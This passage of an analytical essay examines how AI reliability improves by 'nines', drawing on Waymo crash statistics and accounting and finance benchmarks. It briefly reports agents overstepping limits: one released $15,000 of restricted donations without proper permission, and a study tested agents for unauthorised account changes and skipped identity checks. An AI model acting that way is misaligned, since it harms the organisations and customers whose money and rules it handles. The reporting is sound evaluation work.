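Manufacturers have measured such curves. The National Academies trace the method to J. T. Duane's 1964 observation that failures of aircraft accessories followed a power law as testing went on. *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives typical exponents of 0.3 to 0.6 for industrial products whose makers fix faults during testing. At those exponents, cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes about 46 to 2,150 times as much total test time.

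In NIST's worked example, a system fails ten times in 1,500 hours of testing. Three of the failures come in the first 43 hours and only two in the last 700. By the end, the system runs for an estimated 310 hours between failures, though ten failures are too few for a precise estimate and the 80% confidence interval runs from 158 to 549 hours. On the fitted curve, a tenfold improvement to 3,100 hours would take about 130,000 hours of testing in total, or 15 years on one machine. NIST's *NHPP power law* adds that the failure rate stops falling once engineers stop making improvements, so testing alone doesn't add nines.

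These figures measure test time rather than work, so they don't refute Karpathy. A manufacturer can test 100 machines at once, and a software company can test thousands of copies. One change may also fix many flaws. If a new training method made the invoice model better at reading any unfamiliar layout, the model might then handle hundreds of the rarest layouts, and the third nine could take no more work than the first.

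The Technium argues that engineers can't reach the next nine by doing more of the same, and must find a new method or reorganise the work. This may be the best defence of the equal-work rule. Each method could follow its own power law, with engineers switching to a better method before the old one required too much work. But there is no obvious reason why each new method should take the same amount of work to find.

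The assumption that each extra nine costs the same is easiest to justify when the nines come from checking. If each check costs the same and catches 90% of the errors that earlier checks missed, then each nine costs the same too. Rare situations are a problem here as well, since an invoice unusual enough to cause a model error may also get past the software that checks it. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a guide to running online services, is much more pessimistic than Karpathy about costs. It warns that one step up in reliability may cost 100 times more than the step before, because it requires duplicate equipment and engineers have to give up other projects.

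Under a power law, nines can still arrive at a steady pace if resources grow exponentially. In the October interview, Patel said that current construction would multiply the world's available AI computing power tenfold in a year or two, and perhaps more than a hundredfold by the end of the decade. If error rates were inversely proportional to the square root of computing power, a hundredfold increase would add just one nine. Any further nines would have to come from better methods or from spending that kept growing at the same rate.

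METR's time horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months, which gives a rough estimate of how quickly AI gains nines. On a fixed task well within a model's 50% horizon, each additional nine requires the horizon to grow about tenfold under a constant hazard, or 46-fold on a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6. Each nine would therefore take 12 or 20 months, respectively, somewhat faster than Karpathy's pace at Tesla, and three more nines would take three to five years. This estimate assumes that the trend also holds at much higher success rates, which is uncertain.

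### How many nines are worth paying for

Even if every nine takes the same amount of work, each is usually worth less than the last. In Google's example, a service with $1 million in revenue gains at most $900 by going from 99.9% to 99.99%. By the same calculation, going from 99% to 99.9% would gain it at most $9,000.

Suppose each additional nine costs a developer $1 million, and a model handles a million tasks a year at the earlier prices ($5 for a correct output, $2 for a bad email and $2,000 for a bad payment). For invoices, going from 99% to 99.9% is worth $18 million a year, going to 99.99% is worth another $1.8 million, and going to 99.999% another $180,000. For emails, even going from 90% to 99% is worth only $630,000. A developer who wants to recover the cost within a year would stop at four nines (99.99%) for invoices and one nine (90%) for emails.

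Error costs can therefore affect how skilled AI is at a task as well as how useful it is, because they influence which nines developers pay for. AI may eventually be more accurate at some high-stakes work than at casual work. This is less likely where one general-purpose model does both, since an improvement made for invoices may also help with emails.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* describes a case where the returns to added reliability diminish less steeply. If a single failure would permanently end civilisation, each additional nine multiplies the expected time before that failure by ten.

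Further nines also reduce supervision, because each one lets an agent take about ten times as many steps before a person needs to check its work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the march of nines to argue that human effort will keep growing in proportion to the length of the task. That is true for any one agent, but the same arithmetic is also a reason for optimism, because if each nine takes the same amount of work, that amount of work cuts the number of checks by about 90% each time.

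### Patel's objections

Patel asked Karpathy whether software resembles driving. People often say that self-driving took so long because a human driver makes a mistake only every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and that a coding agent wouldn't have to meet such a standard. (These figures are loose, since they match only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year.) But Patel pointed out that an agent writes code constantly, so it would get through seven years' worth of work in much less than seven years. Karpathy agreed, and said that software is in some ways the harder problem because it covers many more kinds of work.

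Seven working years are about 14,000 hours, and 1,000 copies of an agent, each working ten times as fast as a person, would finish that much work in under an hour and a half. This speed doesn't raise the reliability threshold for an ordinary task, because the agents also produce seven years of useful work in that time, but it matters when one error could ruin the company. A programmer who makes a ruinous mistake every seven years may well change jobs before the next one. With the same error rate per unit of work, the 1,000 copies would average more than five such mistakes in an eight-hour day.

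Patel next objected that self-driving engineers had to spend years giving cars basic perception and common sense, which today's general models already have. Using AI in a new field might then be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy partly agreed. He said a special-purpose system may be harder to build because it doesn't emerge from something more general, but he doubted that general models provided as much without extra work as Patel supposed.

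In terms of the invoice table, Patel was saying that general models already handle many of the rare kinds. They probably do, but their gaps are hard to predict. In an April interview, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy complained that a leading model could reorganise 100,000 lines of code but would advise him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, leaving the car behind. A person who could reorganise that much code would almost never make that mistake, so nobody would think to test for it.

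Patel also mentioned two advantages of software. A self-driving car has to react quickly, which he thought limited the size of its model, while most office work can wait for a larger one. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, but expected speed to matter for office work too once huge numbers of people were using the same computers. The other advantage is that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy fully agreed, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. He added that law, insurance and public attitudes would still slow adoption, and wondered what the equivalent of people putting traffic cones on Waymo cars would be.

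Cheap copying may help more than either of them suggested, because it also speeds up the search for rare flaws. A fleet of cars might take years to encounter the rarest situations, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day would receive 3 million in about 43 minutes. The developer benefits only if somebody notices and reports the errors, which is much more likely when a program crashes than when it gives a wrong answer without warning.

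### Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that agents "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee or intern, and that fixing their problems would take about a decade. He changed his mind about coding within months. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December 2025 and basically had since, with "a number of asterisks". By the April interview he was comparing agents to interns. He explained that he had used the latest models over a holiday break, kept asking for larger pieces of code, and eventually couldn't remember when he had last corrected one. He increasingly trusted the agents, and filled a folder with vibe-coded side projects.

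This counts heavily against his forecast of a decade, at least for programming, but less against the march of nines, because he had exempted work such as side projects. His experience also doesn't show that the agents had many nines. If he accepted 100 pieces of code in a row without finding a fault, the error rate could still have been about 3%, and he would have found fewer faults as he came to trust the agents and checked less. Because errors compound over long tasks, gradual progress could also have produced a change this sudden.

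Karpathy still wanted people to supervise agents' work on professional software. He distinguished vibe coding from what he calls *agentic engineering*, using agents to work faster without lowering professional standards or introducing security holes. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an edited version of the interview, Karpathy (2026) says that agents' code sometimes gives him "a heart attack" because it is bloated and brittle even when it works.

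One fault he described involved payments in an app he had built to add pictures to restaurant menus. Users logged in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment company Stripe. The agent matched purchases to users by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for the two accounts could pay and receive nothing. Automated tests that used the same address for both would have missed the fault.

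## Autonomous driving as a test

Karpathy drew the march of nines from his work on self-driving cars, and driving is probably the best-documented case of AI passing a very high reliability threshold. Cars drove themselves in demonstrations for more than 30 years before the public could hire one with nobody at the wheel. For most of that time, either the AI drove poorly, or it drove decently but people couldn't use it because crashes do so much harm.

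### From demonstrations to a service

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, about six years after Karpathy's perfect ride around Palo Alto. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin, on a limited scale, in 2024. (The IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group.)

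Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, and about 39 million across Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). By June 2026, Waymo reported a total of 271 million driverless miles, roughly 50 million of them from the previous three months. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet in October 2026 at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 US metropolitan areas. The company reportedly wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

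Two rivals, Uber and Cruise, each lost most of their autonomous driving programme as a result of one serious crash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, and the Cruise car dragged the victim 20 feet. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

### How reliable a driver has to be

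In 2022, American drivers had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 per million miles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average vehicle was in 3.3 crashes per million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a far lower rate for deaths, 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014.

Waymo estimates that human-driven cars on the city streets where it operates are in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. For a five-mile ride, that is one injury crash in about 53,000 rides, or a success rate of 99.998%. Under the formula for comparing AI with a person, a cheaper robotaxi can be worth using even if it crashes somewhat more often. If removing the driver saves $10 a ride and the average injury crash costs $300,000 (both figures are invented), a robotaxi would be worth using even with an injury crash every 19,000 rides,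 almost three times the human rate.

The public wants a stricter threshold than the formula gives. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They concluded that people would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, and that half the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about 100 times lower than today's. If those ratios apply to injury crashes, the threshold for a five-mile ride is between one crash in 210,000 rides and one in 5.3 million. One good reason for being stricter than the formula is that pedestrians and other drivers share the risk but don't get the $10.

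People may be less demanding in practice than in surveys. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. But those passengers chose to use the cars, whereas pedestrians had no say in whether the cars drove near them.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. The researchers calculated human crash rates from state police and mileage records, matching vehicle types, road types and locations to Waymo's. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%, and did not do significantly worse in any of 11 types of crash.

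Waymo's safety page extends the method to 271 million miles. The human rates exclude freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
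| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 85–99% |

(The ranges follow from Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rates as exact. The last row is based on only three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.)

Waymo is therefore between five and six times as safe as human drivers for injury crashes, which just meets the survey's lower standard. For serious injuries it is about 19 times as safe, well short of 100 times.

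The IIHS study matters a lot because these figures are Waymo's own. Teoh and colleagues read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars between 2021 and 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same areas. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure, although the researchers didn't raise the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

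Many of the remaining crashes are probably other drivers' mistakes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar pattern across companies. For every 100 times another vehicle hit a driverless car from behind in a fairly serious crash, a driverless car hit another vehicle about 12 times. Better AI driving would prevent only some of the remaining crashes.

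One criticism is that many of the cars are empty, so there is nobody inside to injure. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human-driven cars. The figure was 44% when the driverless car had someone in it, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is similar. That seems a good answer for crashes in general, but it doesn't show how safe a passenger is.

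The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a taxi would want to know how the car compares with a sober professional, but Waymo says no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers would allow a comparison across a wide range of crashes.

Almost everything known about driverless safety comes from this one company. According to IIHS, other companies don't publish the miles their driverless cars travel, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes an IIHS spokesman who said there was too little data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis to draw any conclusions. Tesla's record is therefore not yet evidence for or against the error-cost explanation.

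### Why deaths are harder to compare

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by the US research organisation RAND Corporation, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no worse than human drivers'. This figure comes from applying the rule of three to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing the same for injury crashes would take only about 800,000 miles without one, because they are much more common.

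When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, the engineer Philip Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to pass such a test. He was objecting to the company's claim that it was already saving lives. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months. The test is practical only for a large fleet, which the company has to put on the road before it has the result.

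Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, although Zipper says they were not directly responsible for either. With two deaths, the required mileage rises from 275 million to about 580 million. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, pointed out to Zipper that two deaths in Waymo's 127 million miles is worse than the American average of one in about 80 million. But with only two deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Raifman's method would count it against whichever of those vehicles was being assessed. One of the two deaths was in a seven-car crash in San Francisco.

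Software updates add another difficulty. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update, because the old record may not apply to the new software. If companies did this strictly, each version might be replaced before it reached RAND's 275 million miles. Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of data by simulating fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but its strength depends on how realistic Waymo's simulator is.

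### What moves the threshold

Restricting where the cars go makes them succeed more often and makes their failures less serious. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, told Zipper that most of Waymo's driving has been on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo says its main cities have no appreciable snow. The company can add territory as it becomes confident of driving there, and in October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026). This approach resembles that of the company that sends its AI only the invoices it can handle. It also explains why driverless service spread city by city instead of appearing everywhere once the AI was good enough.

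Remote assistance lets a self-driving car ask a human agent for information when it doesn't understand a situation. On a slow city street, the car can often stop and wait for an answer with little risk, but on a freeway, stopping might be as dangerous as guessing.

Sources disagree about how much the agents do. Waymo describes them as providing context, while Zipper writes that they occasionally take the controls. Karpathy told Patel that more people were probably involved than one might expect, though he said he knew nothing specific about Waymo. An outside auditor found that Waymo's programme followed industry best practice, but the number of agents per car isn't public. The crash rates therefore measure the skill of the cars and agents together. They are enough to judge how useful the cars are, provided the agents cost much less than drivers would, but they may overstate the AI's skill.

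Asking for help also works badly when many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars froze and jammed major intersections, whereas a single panicked taxi driver would have blocked only one.

Other faults have affected many cars at once. Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 after minor collisions, according to a Reuters report cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). It issued another recall that December because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses. Crash statistics can miss this kind of error, because a car that passes a school bus illegally usually doesn't hit anyone. In 2026 federal investigators began investigating a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

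Regulators make a company's errors more costly. Since 2014, California has required companies to report even minor crashes of their self-driving test cars. Its regulators fined Cruise after concluding that the company had not been fully truthful about a 2023 crash. The victim of that crash received a settlement of roughly $10 million.

### The same error with a person watching

Driver assistance changes how much harm an error does without changing the AI. These systems steer and brake, but a person must stay alert and be ready to take over. Suppose such a system makes a mistake every 10,000 miles that would injure someone if nobody intervened. On its own, it would cause 100 injury crashes per million miles, about 27 times the human rate on Waymo's streets. If the driver catches 99% of the mistakes, one per million miles gets through, and the car is safer than one driven by an average person.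 A bored driver who catches only 95% lets five through, which makes the car more dangerous than one driven by an average person.

IIHS warns that this boredom is a risk and that many drivers trust the systems too much. Carmakers still sell them widely, while cars that let the driver stop watching in some conditions are very rare. This supports the error-cost explanation, since a system that isn't good enough to drive unsupervised is good enough to sell when somebody is watching. But it does so only modestly, because the two products also do different things for the user. Driver assistance makes driving more comfortable, but the driver still has to be there.

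When testing, robotaxi companies put a trained employee behind the wheel instead, which raises the catch rate but saves no labour.

### Unskilled, or below the threshold

An AI driver can look very skilled or hopeless depending on the measure used. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system designed to drive without supervision under set conditions. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles. At that rate it would complete 98.5% of five-mile trips without a crash, which is higher than the invoice model's 97% success rate. But it crashed about 1,000 times as often as the average human driver, and had only six of the 14 driving competencies the researchers tested.

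The 98.5% figure supports the error-cost explanation. Plenty of people would be happy with software that drafted 98.5% of their emails well, but few would ride to work in a car that crashed every few months. However, jaggedness means uneven skill across tasks that people find similarly hard. Almost any licensed adult can drive five miles without crashing almost every time, so an AI that manages it 98.5% of the time is much worse than a person. If the same AI drafted emails about as well as its user, its skill would be jagged even if it succeeded equally often at both tasks.

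The kinds of mistake self-driving cars make also suggest a lack of skill. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which the cars crash or a human has to take over are routine for people. Cars have driven into floodwater and through a crime scene where police had their guns drawn. A person would avoid both without having to think about the consequences of a mistake. Patel's point that engineers spent years giving cars basic perception and common sense also fits, because they were adding abilities the cars lacked.

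A better test would be to find driving jobs in which crashes do little harm and see whether AI took them over sooner. Off-road hauling is close to this, and the startup Pronto AI switched from self-driving highway trucks to trucks that carry rocks at mines. But mines have less traffic to understand as well as fewer people to hit, so early success there wouldn't show whether the lower risk of harm or the easier driving mattered more.

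The error-cost explanation also predicts that skill will rise gradually while usefulness appears fairly suddenly, when skill passes the threshold. Usefulness did grow very fast, with Waymo's annual driverless miles rising about 500-fold between 2020 and 2024. Waymo's published crash rates don't show a matching gradual improvement. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported the earliest figure, 0.41 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page gave 0.74, and the latest gives 0.67. The first figure represents only about three crashes, so the true rate may not have changed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that incidents per self-driven mile in California fell between late 2020 and late 2024, but by too little to rule out chance.

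One would expect a flat crash rate if Waymo removed the driver only once its cars were good enough, and then focused on covering more streets. Most of the improvement would have come earlier, when employees at the wheel prevented the crashes by which it could have been measured. The public record is therefore consistent with skill rising gradually past a high threshold, but can't confirm that it did.

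The demonstration cars of 2014 were probably good at ordinary driving and bad at rare situations. In a task where mistakes did little harm, skill at the ordinary cases would have made them useful years earlier. Because crashes do so much harm, engineers had to fix the rare cases too, and acquiring that skill seems to account for most of the delay. This is the middle reading, but with skill playing a larger role than the comparison between emails and invoices would suggest.

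## Financial operations as a test

Nearly every driving mistake can hurt someone, so driving offers few chances to compare minor errors with serious ones. That comparison is easier in finance departments, where the same staff use the same records for jobs whose errors range from trivial to ruinous.

| Task | What an error costs | Who usually catches it | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
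| Drafting an analyst's note | Minutes of editing, or embarrassment if clients see it | The analyst or an editor | Yes, before it goes out |
| Coding an expense (choosing its category in the accounts) | A slightly misleading report, sometimes a tax error | An accountant at month-end | Yes, with a correcting entry |
| Matching an invoice to an order | A late payment, or a bill the company didn't owe | A clerk or the supplier | Yes, until the money leaves |
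| Closing the monthly accounts | Bad decisions, and wrong figures carried into later months | A finance manager or auditor | Usually, but old errors are harder to find |
| Sending a payment | Up to the whole amount | The bank or the recipient | Often for cards, rarely for wire transfers |
| Executing a trade | Whatever the price moves before someone reverses it | Automatic limits or a risk manager | Mostly by trading again at the new price |

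Error costs alone don't explain the order in which the six tasks have been automated. If they did, AI would be about equally skilled at all six, and companies would hand over the tasks with the lowest error costs first. But conventional software has traded shares unattended for decades, while leading AI models still often miscode expenses, even though those mistakes are easy to fix.

### Keeping a company's books

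Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes AccountingBench, a test by the New York research team Penrose. Leading models of the time had to close a real software company's books using a year of its financial data. Penrose compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant. After the first month, the strongest models were typically within 1%. Over the following months, the gap grew to more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

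The models sometimes put transactions in the wrong category, or recorded them before working out what the source data meant, and then struggled to correct the mistakes. The total error could have grown over the year even if the models got no worse at accounting. An error of 1% a month, always in the same direction and never corrected, would add up to about 12% in a year. If an accountant had corrected the books each month, the models would have started the next month from the right figures, and the error might never have risen much above 1%.

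*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder test, with 160 tasks set in ten invented companies at month-end. Accountants wrote the tasks, which include reconciling accounts and posting bills, and an average of 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each. Nine models attempted each task eight times and had to find the relevant files themselves. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. No model completed more than 21.5% of the tasks perfectly even once, and none completed more than 2.6% perfectly every time.

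The models would do better on typical bookkeeping than those last two figures suggest. The researchers chose companies whose tasks three earlier models had done badly on, and counting only perfect scores is a strict standard. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of 14 criteria, independently of the others, would complete only about half of the tasks.

Scores have risen since July. *APEX Benchmarks*, a page by Mercor, which built the test, reports that Gemini 4 Argon met 71.5% of the criteria and Claude Fable 5.2 met 70.4%. Some of the rise may come from a change in the test, which now has 100 tasks instead of 160. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that agents "cannot yet reliably close the books".

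In the July study, Benchek and colleagues sorted 74 failures by the three best models and found that none came from misusing the software. Between 59% and 79% of each model's failures were errors of reasoning, often after the model had found the right documents. In one case, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 of restricted donations because it mistook a programme director's report for the donor's written permission.

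Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem (2026), in *Crypto Accounting Bench*, identified a similar weakness more precisely. They gave 12 models the evidence for 118 cryptocurrency transactions and compared the models' entries with those recorded by seven real organisations. In each model's best attempt out of three, the amounts matched 97.8% of the time, but the main account, which reflects the transaction's purpose, matched only 56.3% of the time.

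Both kinds of mistake are easy to correct before the month closes, so that gap reflects a difference in skill rather than in error costs. It may not be jaggedness, though, because people would also find it harder to choose an account, typically from 569 options, than to copy an amount. Some of the "errors" may also have been defensible, since the answer key recorded what the organisation had done, which isn't necessarily what accounting standards recommend.

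### How accurate people are

Accountants disagree about categories too. For *Beyond the AI Hype*, Hapke, Pu and colleagues (2026) hired 12 accountants and final-year accounting students to categorize 2,000 transactions from four businesses, with three people working independently on each transaction. Each person saw a description, an amount and the business's list of categories. Their answers matched a reviewed answer key 79.1% of the time. For 10.4% of the transactions, no two of the three chose the same category.

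The best general-purpose AI model scored 78.8% on the same transactions. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports a later round in which five models beat the human score. The best reached 81%, or 87% with extra context and tools.

Digits sells accounting software, and its product scored 97.8%. Hapke and colleagues, who work there, attribute the product's advantage to information about each business, including how it has recorded similar transactions before. The hired accountants and general-purpose models didn't have this information. A company's regular bookkeeper would have it, and would presumably score well above 79%. Much of the gap between 80% and 98% may therefore reflect knowledge of the company rather than of accounting.

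People are much more accurate at plain data entry. Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, estimated from earlier research that people make undetected mistakes in about 0.5% of simple mechanical actions, such as typing, and about 5% of more complex work, such as writing a program. Models showed a similar pattern in the cryptocurrency test, where they were good at amounts but poor at accounts.

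A model that is right 81% of the time can be a better choice than outsourced accountants but a worse one than a company's own bookkeeper. The same model can therefore be useful to a firm that sends its bookkeeping abroad but not to one that has its own bookkeeper, even if a mistake costs both firms the same.

### Whether finance demands near-perfection

Company accounts are roughly right by design, although Public Accountant expresses a common view that accounting doesn't accept "roughly right". Auditors look for errors that are *material*, meaning large or important enough to affect the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. A common starting point for judging this is 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $50,000 for a company that earns $1 million. If that company's software put 200 expenses of $100 each in the wrong category, the errors would total $20,000. Most would not affect profit,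 because they would only move money from one type of expense to another.

By this standard, the half-million-dollar error in AccountingBench would be material for any company with a profit below $10 million. The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned in 1999 that companies can't rely on a percentage alone, since even a small misstatement can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or conceals an illegal payment. Deciding what is material therefore takes judgement, and *Testing Gen AI platforms* (2025), published by the British accountancy body ICAEW, said that the case for using chatbots to calculate materiality had not yet been made.

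A task can require much less accuracy when few of the errors are material. The people in the Digits study took about 34 seconds per transaction. Suppose an accountant needs five minutes to find and fix each wrong category. An AI whose output goes straight into the books then saves time only if it categorizes more than about 89% of transactions correctly. If only one wrong category in five matters enough to fix, the threshold falls to about 43%. None of the general-purpose models that Digits tested would meet the first threshold, but all the leading ones would meet the second.

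*Reconciliation*, which means comparing two records of the same money, also makes finance more tolerant of errors. If a clerk enters a $450 payment as $540, the company's ledger will differ from its bank statement by $90. Software can make these comparisons easily, so duplicates and typing errors rarely last long. But reconciliation can't catch an error if both records still agree.

In a sample task from *APEX-Accounting*, a law firm had paid $23,500 to contract lawyers and wrongly recorded the payment as an ordinary expense rather than as costs advanced on behalf of a client. Both of the firm's records of such advances therefore showed a balance of zero. The model Muse Spark 1.1 compared them, found that they matched and reported that the ledger needed no correction. It met 11 of the 24 criteria but missed the error that the task was designed to test for.

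Reconciliation is thus best at catching wrong amounts, but AI already gets most amounts right. It helps much less with wrong accounts, which made up most of the errors Khattab and colleagues found. People have to catch those, and they sometimes miss them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, note that auditors frequently miss errors despite extensive checks. In a study of AI bookkeeping that Murray (2025) describes, junior staff were more likely than experienced colleagues to accept the software's entries at face value, even when it had flagged them as uncertain.

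Fraud detection is a clearer case of finance tolerating errors. Banks have used neural networks to score card payments since the early 1990s, and the software can block a payment before any person sees it. Suppose 1,000 in every million payments are fraudulent, and a system blocks 800 of them along with 0.5% of the legitimate ones. It will block about 5,000 legitimate payments, so about six in seven blocked payments will be legitimate. Including the 200 frauds it misses, the system makes about 5,200 mistakes, compared with 1,000 if the bank approved every payment.

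The bank should still use it. If each fraud costs $300 and each false alarm costs $20 in annoyance, the system prevents $240,000 of fraud at a cost of about $100,000. Customers can usually undo a false alarm by confirming the purchase and trying again. The software is useful because its most common mistake costs little, even though other mistakes in the same field are very expensive.

### Payments and trades

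Sending money leaves less room for error, and AI agents still get amounts wrong. In the Princeton study's simulated airline, Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks, or gave in to customers trying to get around the rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of precise numerical reasoning. The agents also had to work out what the airline's policy entitled each customer to, which may be harder than the arithmetic. Many of the tasks involved refunds, cancellations or changes to bookings, so agents had many chances to get an amount wrong. A company using these agents should expect this kind of mistake, though the result doesn't show that they are worse with money than with identity checks.

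Agents also do poorly at customer support for banks. On τ³-Banking, a test with 97 tasks such as resolving disputed payments, Mercor lists a top score of 59.8%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.1%, compared with 82.4% on a set of professional tasks in investment banking, law and consulting. The two tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so the gap may not reflect a real difference in skill. But it doesn't support the idea that AI is already as good at handling customers' accounts as it is at analysis and is held back only by the consequences of mistakes.

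People also make expensive payment errors. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the payment. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank won its case only on appeal, two years later.

Speed can make an error just as expensive. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It was using conventional software, not AI. The SEC found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, where a defective old function then started running. The function kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled, and made more than 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

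Knight's success rate would have given little warning, because the other seven servers initially handled their orders correctly. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails referring to the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault. Exchanges cancelled the trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved, and Knight had to sell its unwanted positions at a loss.

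The losses averaged about $10 million a minute. If they built up evenly, an automatic limit that stopped trading after one minute would have cut the total by a factor of about 45, reducing the expected loss from this fault as much as adding 1.7 nines to the software's reliability. US rules already required brokers to have such controls, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million because its controls were inadequate.

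Spending limits can also cap the losses from an AI agent's errors. Visa's scheme for AI shopping agents, announced in 2025, lets cardholders set these limits in advance. An agent that can spend at most $100 may still buy the wrong thing, but it can't make an error as large as Citibank's.

### What companies automate

Companies have gone furthest in automating entries that they can correct later. Microsoft's *Accounting and Financial Operations* describes an agent that the company's finance department uses to post journal entries through its accounting system, which enforces controls and helps eliminate duplicates. OpenAI says its finance team aims for a "zero-day close", in which managers can see reconciled accounts at any time. ICAEW suggests letting AI propose classifications for transactions and having a person quickly check that they make sense.

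The highest figure for automation comes from the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in the accounting software company Rillet. a16z's *Month-End Is Now Just Another Day* reports that 99.86% of the journal entries it surveyed at Rillet's customers needed no manual work. An entry that nobody touched could still be wrong, so this isn't an accuracy rate. Many of the entries probably needed no AI, because fixed rules can post a monthly rent payment or a subscription fee.

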